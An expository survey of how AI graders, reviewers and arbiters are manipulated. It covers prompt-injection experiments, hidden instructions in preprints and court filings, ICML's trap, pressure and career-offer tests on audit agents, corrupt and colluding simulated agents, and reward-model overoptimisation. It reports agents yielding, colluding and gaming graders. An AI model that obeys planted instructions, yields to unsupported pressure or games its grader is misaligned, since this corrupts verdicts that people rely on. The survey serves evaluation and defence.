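| Model | Parameters | Largest rise in share of papers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22 billion | 86 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 82 |
| Falcon 3 | 10 billion | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 48 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 39 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 38 |
| Tulu 3 | 8 billion | 35 |
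| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 2 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | 0 |

Among the open models, size is a poor guide to how well a model resists these attacks. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are about equally large, yet Gemma's worst result is more than twice as bad as Qwen3's. On 13 of the 15 attacks, Qwen3's acceptance rate rose by less than 4 points or not at all, but a misspelled command raised it by 38 points. A buyer who had tried only a few attacks on Qwen3 could easily have concluded that it was safe.

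Invented endorsements often backfired. A claim that other experts had already approved the paper lowered its score by about 4 points out of 35 with Falcon 3 and almost 1 point with GPT-5. Sahoo and colleagues think the stronger models treat such claims as noise.

They also describe GPT-5 mini as significantly more vulnerable than GPT-5, but this seems overstated, since its largest average gain was under 2 points out of 35 and none of the attacks made it accept more papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the commercial models against orders disguised as puzzles. Sahoo and colleagues hypothesize that training a model to follow complicated instructions makes it more likely to work out a disguised order and then obey it, but 13 points amounts to only about six papers.

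An attack that fails on all 50 papers could still have a true success rate of several per cent, which is enough to matter if a party can try repeatedly.

Injections also work when they are in a different language from the submission. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied graders that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They inserted text in eight languages, including Arabic, Irish and Swahili, and compared the verdicts of two open models with human judgments. Without any injection, the false positive rate was 22% for GPT-OSS-20B and 26% for Qwen3-32B. An injected order in English raised these rates to 69% and 54%.

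An order in Russian raised Qwen3's false-positive rate to 62%, more than one in English did. GPT-OSS responded much less to orders in other languages. Russian raised its rate to 38%, while Irish and Swahili left it slightly below where it started. Vo and colleagues write that injections raise false positives in every language and model, but their figures for Irish and Swahili contradict this. Still, a filter that looks for suspicious English words will miss an order in Russian that a multilingual grader may follow.

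They also tried repeating the words of the query in an irrelevant passage. This raised false positives to between 25% and 31% for GPT-OSS and between 30% and 38% for Qwen3, depending on the language. The repetition works by making an irrelevant passage resemble a relevant one. The added text contains no instructions, so it is not prompt injection in the strict sense, and a defence that looks for commands will not detect it.

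### Hidden prompts in academic papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. All the papers were on arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the journal Nature separately found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

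Lin also found 18 papers. Ten contained hidden instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review, listing which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Such an outline manipulates the reasons as well as the verdict, because a review with a few mild criticisms looks more genuine than one with none. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But authors could have hidden text in the version they sent to a conference and removed it before posting the paper, so the true number is probably higher.

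One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who let an AI do their work against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would ask for something that doesn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper. Many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another, and Lin classes the practice as questionable research conduct without judging whether each author meant to cheat.

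These particular texts probably had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the model ignored its request to leave out negatives. The model's review was positive, but it was also positive without the hidden text. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports that very simple injections raised acceptance to as high as 100%, but also that many models accepted more than 95% of papers anyway. An injection can change little when the reviewer already accepts nearly everything. Lin found that hidden orders also failed when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

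The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned that authors were hiding instructions in their submissions after it had chosen its papers for 2025, and found a handful of cases among those it had accepted. A statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July calls such text scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. The statement compares the author to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. ICML let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported them to its oversight committee.

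The 2026 rules of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treat an instruction to an AI hidden in a paper as attempted collusion. If a reviewer's AI obeys the instruction and produces a positive review, the reviewer is also responsible, because they gave the paper to the AI.

ICML set the heaviest penalty. Its *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 makes an injection in one paper grounds for rejecting every paper by the same author, whether or not all the authors knew about it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, urge heads of research groups to watch what their co-authors submit, since one student's hidden sentence could get all of a group's submissions rejected that year. The rule raises the penalty, the economists' F, far above the value of any single acceptance, and gives every co-author a reason to check the file. ICML planned to run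 injection detectors on submissions. In February it added that it would not penalise hidden text whose only purpose is to detect AI use by reviewers.

ICML then used that kind of text itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked each review that contained its pair. The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which Agarwal and colleagues link to 398 of those reviewers.

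NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted the same method in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converted a paper to another format, saw the hidden text and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He reversed the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. The committee has told reviewers who ask not to mark papers down for hidden text, but those who never ask may still do so. Reviewers can't tell from a hidden instruction who wrote it, so a rule that automatically punishes the author could punish someone who didn't write it.

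### The Galileu case

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished lawyers for hiding an order to AI systems in a client's claim, in white letters on a white background. According to *Prompt Injection* (Ben Ammar and Shearman, 2026), the order was for any AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. Galileu, the Brazilian judiciary's AI tool, detected the text. The court called it an attack on the credibility of the institution's AI tools, fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, and notified the authority responsible for professional discipline. It did not hold the client responsible, because the lawyers had drafted the document.

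Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, puts the claim at R$842,500.87, which makes the fine about R$84,250. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports the fine as $16,000.

The wording suggests that the instruction may have been aimed at an AI helping the defendant's lawyers draft their defence, since contesting a claim is the defendant's job. A defence that left the documents unchallenged would have damaged the defendant's case without corrupting the court's own AI. In adversarial proceedings, both the arbiter's software and the other side's process each submission, and a party can gain by fooling either.

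Ben Ammar and Shearman, writing in July, knew of no other ruling that had punished prompt injection, but PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) had reported one in Brazil in June. It said a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, had fined a lawyer R$32,800 for hidden commands. In July, the state court of Acre adopted guidance that treats hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation, along with a security protocol against them, according to the Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

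The practice then reached Brazil's Supreme Court. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (2026) reports that two justices voted in September to fine a lawyer in the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed anguish. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to write his votes. On 1 October, Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for a prompt injection in the case of a man accused over the 8 January attacks. Later that month, DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reported that a ruling from Pará on the subject had become a reference in a US case.

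Fines of this size may not deter much by themselves. If the fine is a tenth of the claim and the injection costs nothing to add, the expected gain exceeds the expected fine whenever the injection raises the chance of winning by more than a tenth of the chance of getting caught. An injection that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning would therefore be profitable on average unless the court caught more than half of all attempts. Lawyers are probably deterred more by the threat of professional discipline than by the fine, and they bear the penalty while the client collects most of the gain. Parties without a lawyer don't face professional discipline.

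These cases are also little evidence of how often injections succeed, because courts can punish only the ones they find. White text on a white page is among the easiest to find. Once software exposes it, there is hardly any innocent explanation for it, whereas an instruction written into a visible paragraph could pass for clumsy writing.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

AI models have become better at resisting simple, fixed injections. A sentence demanding full marks could add 2 marks out of 10 to the grade given by a small model from 2024, but it has almost no effect on the better commercial models of late 2025. A student who copies such a sentence from the internet is now more likely to be caught than to gain marks.

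ICML's trap is evidence that models have not learned to resist hidden instructions in general. When the organisers tested it shortly before their January 2026 deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, though they were of roughly the same generation as those that resisted in the Wharton test. The most likely explanation is that the Wharton text demanded full marks, which plainly conflicts with the job of marking, while ICML's only asked for two harmless phrases to be included. If so, newer models have become good at refusing one recognisable kind of improper order but still treat the text of a submission as a source of instructions. The Wharton graders also worked from a strict rubric, which may have helped them resist.

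An adaptive attacker isn't limited to demands for full marks. Wanjura and colleagues tested two fixed texts and warn that more sophisticated ones could be more effective. Sahoo and colleagues tested 15, but did not revise them after seeing how each model responded. Adaptive searches beat fixed attacks on most of the small open graders and chatbot defences described earlier, but those tests don't provide a success rate against the best commercial models working as graders. Neither the 73.8% figure from one small open model nor the near-zero figures from fixed tests are a good estimate of what a determined party could achieve against them.

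How much this matters depends on the stakes. A school that marks essays with a strong model faces mostly copied tricks, so the fixed tests reflect its risk fairly well. A marketplace whose largest seller appears in 1,000 disputes should expect somebody to search for an injection that works on its particular arbiter. If the marketplace needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts, it will also be tempted to use a smaller, cheaper model, which would make that search easier.

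## Flattery, pressure and offers of payment

A hidden instruction works only if the arbiter mistakes it for an order from its operator. Parties can also try to sway an AI arbiter as they would a human one, by praising it, arguing with it, or offering it something in return for a favorable verdict.

### What a bribe could be to a model

A language model can't keep a payment, though the company that runs it could, but an offer of money can still change the model's output, as any other text in its input can. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' work with and without such offers. When offered money, one model rated its own motivation before the task at 85 rather than 81, but the average rating of its work was 5.01 rather than 5.11.

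Some offers appeal to the role a model is playing. For example, a client might offer a job to a model whose operator's prompt says it is a senior auditor. A real senior auditor would value that offer, and a model that stays in character might respond as a tempted auditor would.

Other offers serve the goal the operator assigned. Suppose the marketplace tells its arbiter to reduce the backlog of coffee-machine disputes, and the large seller offers to concede 50 small cases if it wins a big one. Accepting would reduce the backlog, so the offer could influence even a model that isn't playing a character with a career.

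A party can also pressure the arbiter without offering anything, by flattering it, insisting, claiming expertise or pleading hardship. Models tend to be sycophantic, which gives some reason to expect these tactics to work.

### The audit experiment

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested how models current in October 2026 responded to social pressure and to offers made to the role they were playing. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm who was checking the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. The six cases concerned reserves, which are sums a company sets aside for expected losses such as unpaid bills or warranty claims. In every case, management had recorded a smaller reserve than the audit team expected. In one, it had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the team expected $1.9 to $2 million.

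The model read management's explanation, either alone or with three supporting documents, then gave its own estimate. Wang put the estimates on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the team's expected range. Each of the twelve settings paired one model with one level of reasoning effort. With only the explanation, the GPT-6 models averaged 100 and the others between 83 and 97. Adding the documents moved the estimates significantly toward management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings, by 10 to 70 points. These models therefore changed their judgments when they got evidence, which is the second condition of incorruptibility.

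The models then received a challenge that contained no evidence. It stated that someone had reviewed the model's estimate, considered it too high or too low, had no further information to provide, and wanted the model to reconsider. The challenger was the engagement partner (the senior person in charge of the audit), a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The control was a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. Altogether, the models gave 9,050 second judgments.

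The table shows the average change in points for seven of the settings. A minus sign means that the estimate moved toward management's figure.

| Setting | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Peer: "too high" | Peer: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | −4 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
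| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −14 | +13 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | −59 | +77 | −18 | +50 | +3 | +71 |
| Qwen3.8, with reasoning | −41 | +33 | −30 | +25 | −6 | +9 |

Compared with the neutral message, the partner's challenge shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings. Peers and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. After a correction for running twelve tests, these counts fall to eight for the partner, six for the reviewer and three for peers, so the evidence that peers influence the estimate is much weaker.

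The CFO had far less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the five GPT-6 settings, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did not move toward management's figure in any trial. Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials and the two Qwen settings in about a quarter.

The models seem to discount people with a stake in the outcome, wherever those people work. To test whether the models simply trusted colleagues and distrusted outsiders, Wang added a reviewer from another firm who gains nothing from the result. In no setting did this reviewer move the estimate significantly less than a peer did.

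This is encouraging for arbiters, because every party to a dispute has a stake. But the experiment did not test false identities. The models identified the speaker from a label in the message, and in a real dispute the parties write their own messages. A seller could attribute an opinion to an independent repair technician, and the arbiter might then give it the weight that these models gave the outside reviewer.

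When the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 changed their reserve figures under challenge, they almost always raised them, while Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma moved theirs in whichever direction the challenger pushed. A larger reserve is the cautious choice in accounting, but a dispute over $200 has no agreed cautious side, so it is hard to predict which party an arbiter's tendency toward caution would favor.

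When a model changed its estimate under pressure, its written reasons usually showed a recalculation from the case file and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases. An auditor who read only the final reasons would usually find a plausible calculation and no sign that anyone had asked for a different number.

### Career offers

In some messages, the partner or the CFO also hinted at a career benefit. The partner said that promotions were coming up and that the model was the front runner. The CFO said that the company would soon be recruiting and was impressed with the model's work. For comparison, Wang wrote filler versions of about the same length that mentioned things like a change in meeting times.

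The offers did not make the models yield more in any of the twelve settings. Across all twelve, estimates moved 5.8 points less in the challenger's direction with an offer than with filler. The offers also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to escalate to a superior and 59 points more likely to use words such as "threat" or "independence" in their reasons. In one rationale, Opus 5.5 called the CFO's remark "a self-interest threat to my independence".

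It is less clear that the offers made the models firmer. Adding filler to the bare challenge reduced yielding in every setting, so part of the effect comes from adding any extra sentence. Both offers also praised the model, and an earlier version of the partner's filler, which said that the file was in good order, reduced yielding by itself. Compared with that version, the offers reduced yielding significantly in only four settings, none of them with GPT-6, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Those models hardly yielded to the CFO's bare challenge, so a job offer could reduce their yielding very little.

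Still, the offers did not work, and the models usually flagged them. Wang also lists several limits. Each model faced only one push, and the offers were hints, with no explicit exchange of a job for a lower estimate. The experiment used one fictional client and no human participants. There was no correct answer, so it measured changes in the estimates, not their accuracy. Results can also change when a vendor updates a model. When Wang ran the same challenges a second time, the share of trials in which Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate rose by 8 percentage points.

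### Officials in a simulated government

Wang's models had no tools and nobody to make deals with. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave each AI agent the role of a government institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own objectives and powers. A favour from one institution to another could therefore serve an agent's assigned goals.

The experiments used three structures of authority, labelled communist, socialist and federal. The communist structure concentrates power in a central executive and planning authority. The socialist one has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy, and the federal one separates powers roughly as the United States does. All three are stylised templates and do not describe real countries.

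Gemini 3 Flash scored 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of abuse. "Core corruption" covers eight of these, including bribery, theft, extortion and favouritism. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one qualifying segment.

| Model | Structure | Runs | Any governance failure | Core corruption | Severe core corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Communist | 8 | 88 | 75 | 50 |
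| GPT-5 mini | Socialist | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | Federal | 12 | 75 | 42 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Communist | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Socialist | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Federal | 10 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail in practically every run whatever the structure, as one small Qwen model did. Both models in the table did best under the socialist template. GPT-5 mini showed broadly similar failures when the political labels were removed from its prompts.

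The figures don't clearly show that structure matters more than the model, however. Under the communist template, GPT-5 mini's rate of core corruption was 65 points higher than Claude's, a wider gap than either model showed between any two structures. Claude did worst under the federal template, while GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist one. A safer conclusion is that a model's record under one structure is a poor guide to its record under another, so a marketplace should test its arbiter inside the process where it will work.

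Each row has 8 to 12 runs, so one run changes a percentage by 8 to 13 points. The templates also differ in ways other than their structure of authority, such as the number of agents, which ranges from 21 to 28.

The AI scorer is another source of error. On a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of its flags, and it missed 26% of the segments that people considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that the reported rates are slightly too low. But one wrong flag in a long transcript makes the whole run count as corrupt, so the rates could just as well be too high.

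### Flattering a grader

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested flattery in *Can You Trick the Grader?* They asked 14 graders to mark incorrect solutions to mathematics problems on a scale of 0 to 5, and then to mark the same solutions with persuasive language added. Praising the grader doesn't affect whether a calculation is right, so any rise in the mark breaks the first condition of incorruptibility.

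They report the results in most detail for four graders, each tested on six sets of problems, which makes 24 comparisons for every technique.

| What the added text did | Comparisons in which the mark rose | Average rise in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed the writer's effort and expected it to count | 23 | 2.3% |
| Claimed that the grader had approved similar work | 22 | 3.6% |
| Appealed to the grader's role or values | 20 | 2.3% |
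| Cited an expert's approval | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattered the grader | 16 | 1.2% |
| Claimed that most people agreed | 11 | 1.4% |
| Asked for sympathy | 7 | 0.9% |

Flattery was one of the weaker techniques. The average rise of 1.2% is about 0.04 points on a typical mark of 3.6. This overstates the effect, because the average leaves out every comparison in which the mark stayed the same or fell. GPT-4o, the strictest of the four graders, gave flattering solutions lower marks on five of the six problem sets.

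Combining persuasion techniques raised marks more than using one alone. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its average mark on one set from 3.02 to 3.34 when the text it was grading both claimed past approval and appealed to the grader's role. Telling the grader to ignore persuasion only partly reduced the bias. Asking it to reason before giving a mark tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language carried over into the reasoning.

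These graders are mostly from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the ranking fits what Wang found later, since a claim about precedent or expertise, unlike praise, gives a model something that looks like a reason.

### Arguing after the verdict

Some arbiters accept replies to their verdicts, which gives the losing party a chance to reopen the case. The software adds the objection to the conversation after the verdict, and the model computes its next answer from the whole text. The first verdict is only part of that text, so the model can reverse it as long as the software keeps accepting messages.

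*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) measured how often a challenge changes an AI grader's verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged which answer was better in 100 pairs. They changed 2 of their 200 verdicts when asked the same question again, and none when neutrally asked to reconsider. They changed 49% when a challenger favoured the answer they had rejected, and 74% when the challenger claimed that experts disagreed with them.

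Where people had also judged the answers, 64% of these reversals moved the verdict away from the human choice. The graders had rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 in every case, so these ratings did not predict which verdicts would flip.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenger would favour without regard to the first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts flipped, and the graders chose the challenger's answer no more often than they had without a challenge. These figures imply that the graders abandoned their verdict about a fifth of the time whether the challenger opposed it or agreed with it. Opposing challenges therefore succeeded far less often than the 49% in the first test, so that figure probably depends heavily on the details of the procedure.

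A party that cannot steer the grader can still gain by arguing with it. When only two outcomes are possible, any change of verdict helps the party who has just lost, so the loser always has a reason to argue, while the winner does better to keep quiet.

A party also gains an advantage if it can decide when the argument ends. In a series of three challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to authority, and 19% after an argument about the answers themselves. Of the 59 verdicts, 27 changed at some point, so a party that can stop as soon as the verdict goes its way benefits from all 27 changes.

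Both graders are old, but more recent systems have the same weakness to some extent. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two AI referees score papers submitted to a 2025 conference, then sent them confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. The referees tended to give way. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers became less accurate after reading authors' rebuttals, possibly because of sycophancy. Human reviewers seem harder to move this way. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), replies backed by evidence tended to go with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect.

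Estimates for newer models in ordinary conversation are lower but uncertain. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, acting as tutors, gave in to a student's pressure in about 14% of cases. *FIGS* (2026) put four rebuttals to a newer model, Luna, and had graders look for sycophancy in 400 of its replies. Under an existing scoring method, GPT-4o flagged 93 of the replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 of the same replies. The paper's own method flagged 57, but some of these kept the correct conclusion and only added flattery or hedging, which would not harm the winning party if an arbiter did it.

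### Customers and witnesses with something to gain

The client's CFO in Wang's experiment stated an opinion and gave no supporting facts. Parties to a real dispute usually assert facts, and models handle factual claims much less well.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4o customer-service agent with simulated airline customers, who made 20 requests that the airline's rules forbade, four times each. The agent broke the rules for 42.5% of customers who simply asked and 50% of those who made emotional appeals. The rate rose to 70% for customers who had studied the rules, invented circumstances in which the request would be allowed, and left out whatever would disqualify them. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these rates are out of date, but the comparison shows why a test that covers only pleading and insistence can make an arbiter look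 safer than it is.

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested newer models on testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome. The models read 100 sales calls and decided whether each deal was acceptable. In 31 calls, the salesperson said the order fitted the customer's budget or timetable when the company's price list or installation policy showed otherwise. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, each approved 87% to 97% of these bad deals.

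Balakavi describes this as persuasion rather than a lack of information, but the main test can't separate the two. The models read only the call, without the price list or the policy, so they couldn't tell that the claim was false. Nearly all the bad deals contained a false assurance, leaving almost none without one for comparison. Balakavi accepts that the test doesn't prove the claim caused the error.

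The follow-up tests suggest that missing records explain much of the problem, at least for strong models. Claude Sonnet 5 approved 30 of the 31 bad deals when it saw only the call. When its prompt included the price list and it had to answer separately for each requirement, it caught 16 of 19 budget failures and 7 of 10 timetable failures. The older GPT-4o mini did worse overall with the records because it began rejecting good deals too.

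The danger for the marketplace is a case in which only one side has supplied facts. These models almost always treated the salesperson's claim as true, though they could reasonably have answered that it was unverified. If a seller writes that the machine passed inspection before shipping and nobody has the inspection record, an arbiter that behaves like these models will probably accept the statement, even though it would ignore the seller's opinion that the buyer deserves to lose.

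### Obvious and disguised offers

Wang's models flagged a client's job offer far more often than a partner's hint of promotion. Opus 5.5 named the job offer as a threat in every rationale and the hint of promotion in none. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 89% and 4% of rationales, respectively. Auditors' professional code lists employment with a client as a threat to independence, but not promotion within the firm. The models may have been recognising a textbook example rather than working out that someone was offering a benefit for changing the estimate.

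Flagging an offer is also different from resisting it. Given the promotion hint, Opus 5.5 never called it a threat, yet moved only 1 point in the partner's direction. Gemma without reasoning called it a threat in 28% of its rationales and still moved 13 points on average. Tests of arbiters should therefore measure whether the verdict changes and treat the arbiter's comments about the offer as a separate result.

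The wording of an offer can affect whether a model accepts it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve models tools that would let them collude unfairly in competitive games. Some agents acknowledged that a tool was unfair and took it anyway, and acceptance varied with the agent's objectives and the offer's phrasing. According to the paper, an agent may refuse a tool described as unfair but accept the same tool without that description. This is the closest evidence on offers that serve a model's assigned goal, though the agents were players, not judges.

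Pressure can also change a grader's verdicts without the grader mentioning it in its reasoning. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three graders whether other models' answers were safe, and in some conditions added a sentence about what the scores would lead to, such as retraining or shutting down the model under review. The graders mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, one grader flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful answers, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of that grader's 4,560 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

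These were older open models, and the added sentence was in the system prompt, where parties normally can't write. Most of the shifts were also smaller than the largest one. Still, the sentence made no offer or request, so a filter for bribes or orders would probably miss it. A student who mentions in an essay that a low mark would end their scholarship applies similar pressure, although Gupta and colleagues did not test text in the submission.

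The best recent models therefore appear to resist open career offers and unsupported opinions from people who obviously stand to gain. They resist less well when the challenger seems to be a superior or a neutral professional, and they tend to accept an interested party's factual claims when they have no record to check them against. None of these experiments shows that a model which reports an obvious bribe would also resist a disguised one. A tester could check this by presenting the same benefit first as an explicit exchange, then as a hint, then as an ordinary fact about the case, and comparing the verdicts.

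## Reward models and graders that can be won over by appearance

Training makes any phrase that happens to score well more common, even an empty one. A model can therefore learn to win over a grader without first thinking of doing so, unlike a person who flatters an arbiter or hints at a job offer.

A model in training gets more attempts at its grader than any other party does. The large seller in the coffee-machine disputes brings 1,000 cases, but a training run might have the reward model score a million answers. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, about 100 such answers will turn up even if training doesn't make them more common, and each one makes the next a little more likely. The seller also has to pay for every attempt, while in training the developer pays and wants the scores to go up.

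### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimisation means training or selecting so hard against a grader's score that true quality falls while the score rises. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of answers, and paying people to judge that many is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model instead of people and treating its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. Each proxy learned from a sample of the gold model's choices and had to predict the rest, just as an ordinary reward model does with people's choices.

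Gao and colleagues optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, changes the model in response to the scores.

Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would have produced. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer y with probability π₀(y), and the optimised one gives it with probability π(y), then

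KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where log is the natural logarithm and the average runs over the optimised model's answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It behaves roughly like the square of a distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

True reward followed a different curve for each method:

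R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the rise in the gold score above the starting model's average. In the first formula, α is the initial rate at which optimisation improves the answers, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Both depend on the reward model's size and training data, and researchers must fit them separately for each method.

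In best-of-n selection with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67, which corresponds to choosing among about 43 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 182,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring more than 90% of the possible gain. Between 43 and 1,000 answers, the chosen answer's true reward falls by about a fifth while its proxy score keeps rising. At around 182,000 answers, the chosen answer is on average no better than the first one the model would have written. A developer who watches only the proxy score will not notice the decline.

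Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain. With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a d of about 10.3, but the fitted values differ between the methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare them.

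Picking the answer with the highest score favors lucky errors as well as quality, so the winner's score will tend to overstate its quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then only half of any increase in the score reflects higher quality. This kind of error would slow the improvement but could never reverse it. Since quality actually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or cause. The highest scores probably come increasingly from strange answers, unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

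Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy (the model under training) gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at about the same distance. Adding a penalty for KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, so it helps only if the developer knows when to stop.

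### What later work changed

Some newer training methods adjust the model directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

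Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model, in which the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain over the starting model cannot exceed

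σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise this limit, and with an imperfect reward model it risks doing harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM).

This is a slow rate. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 to the K the data can support. In best-of-n selection, that increase in K means choosing among roughly twice as many answers. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

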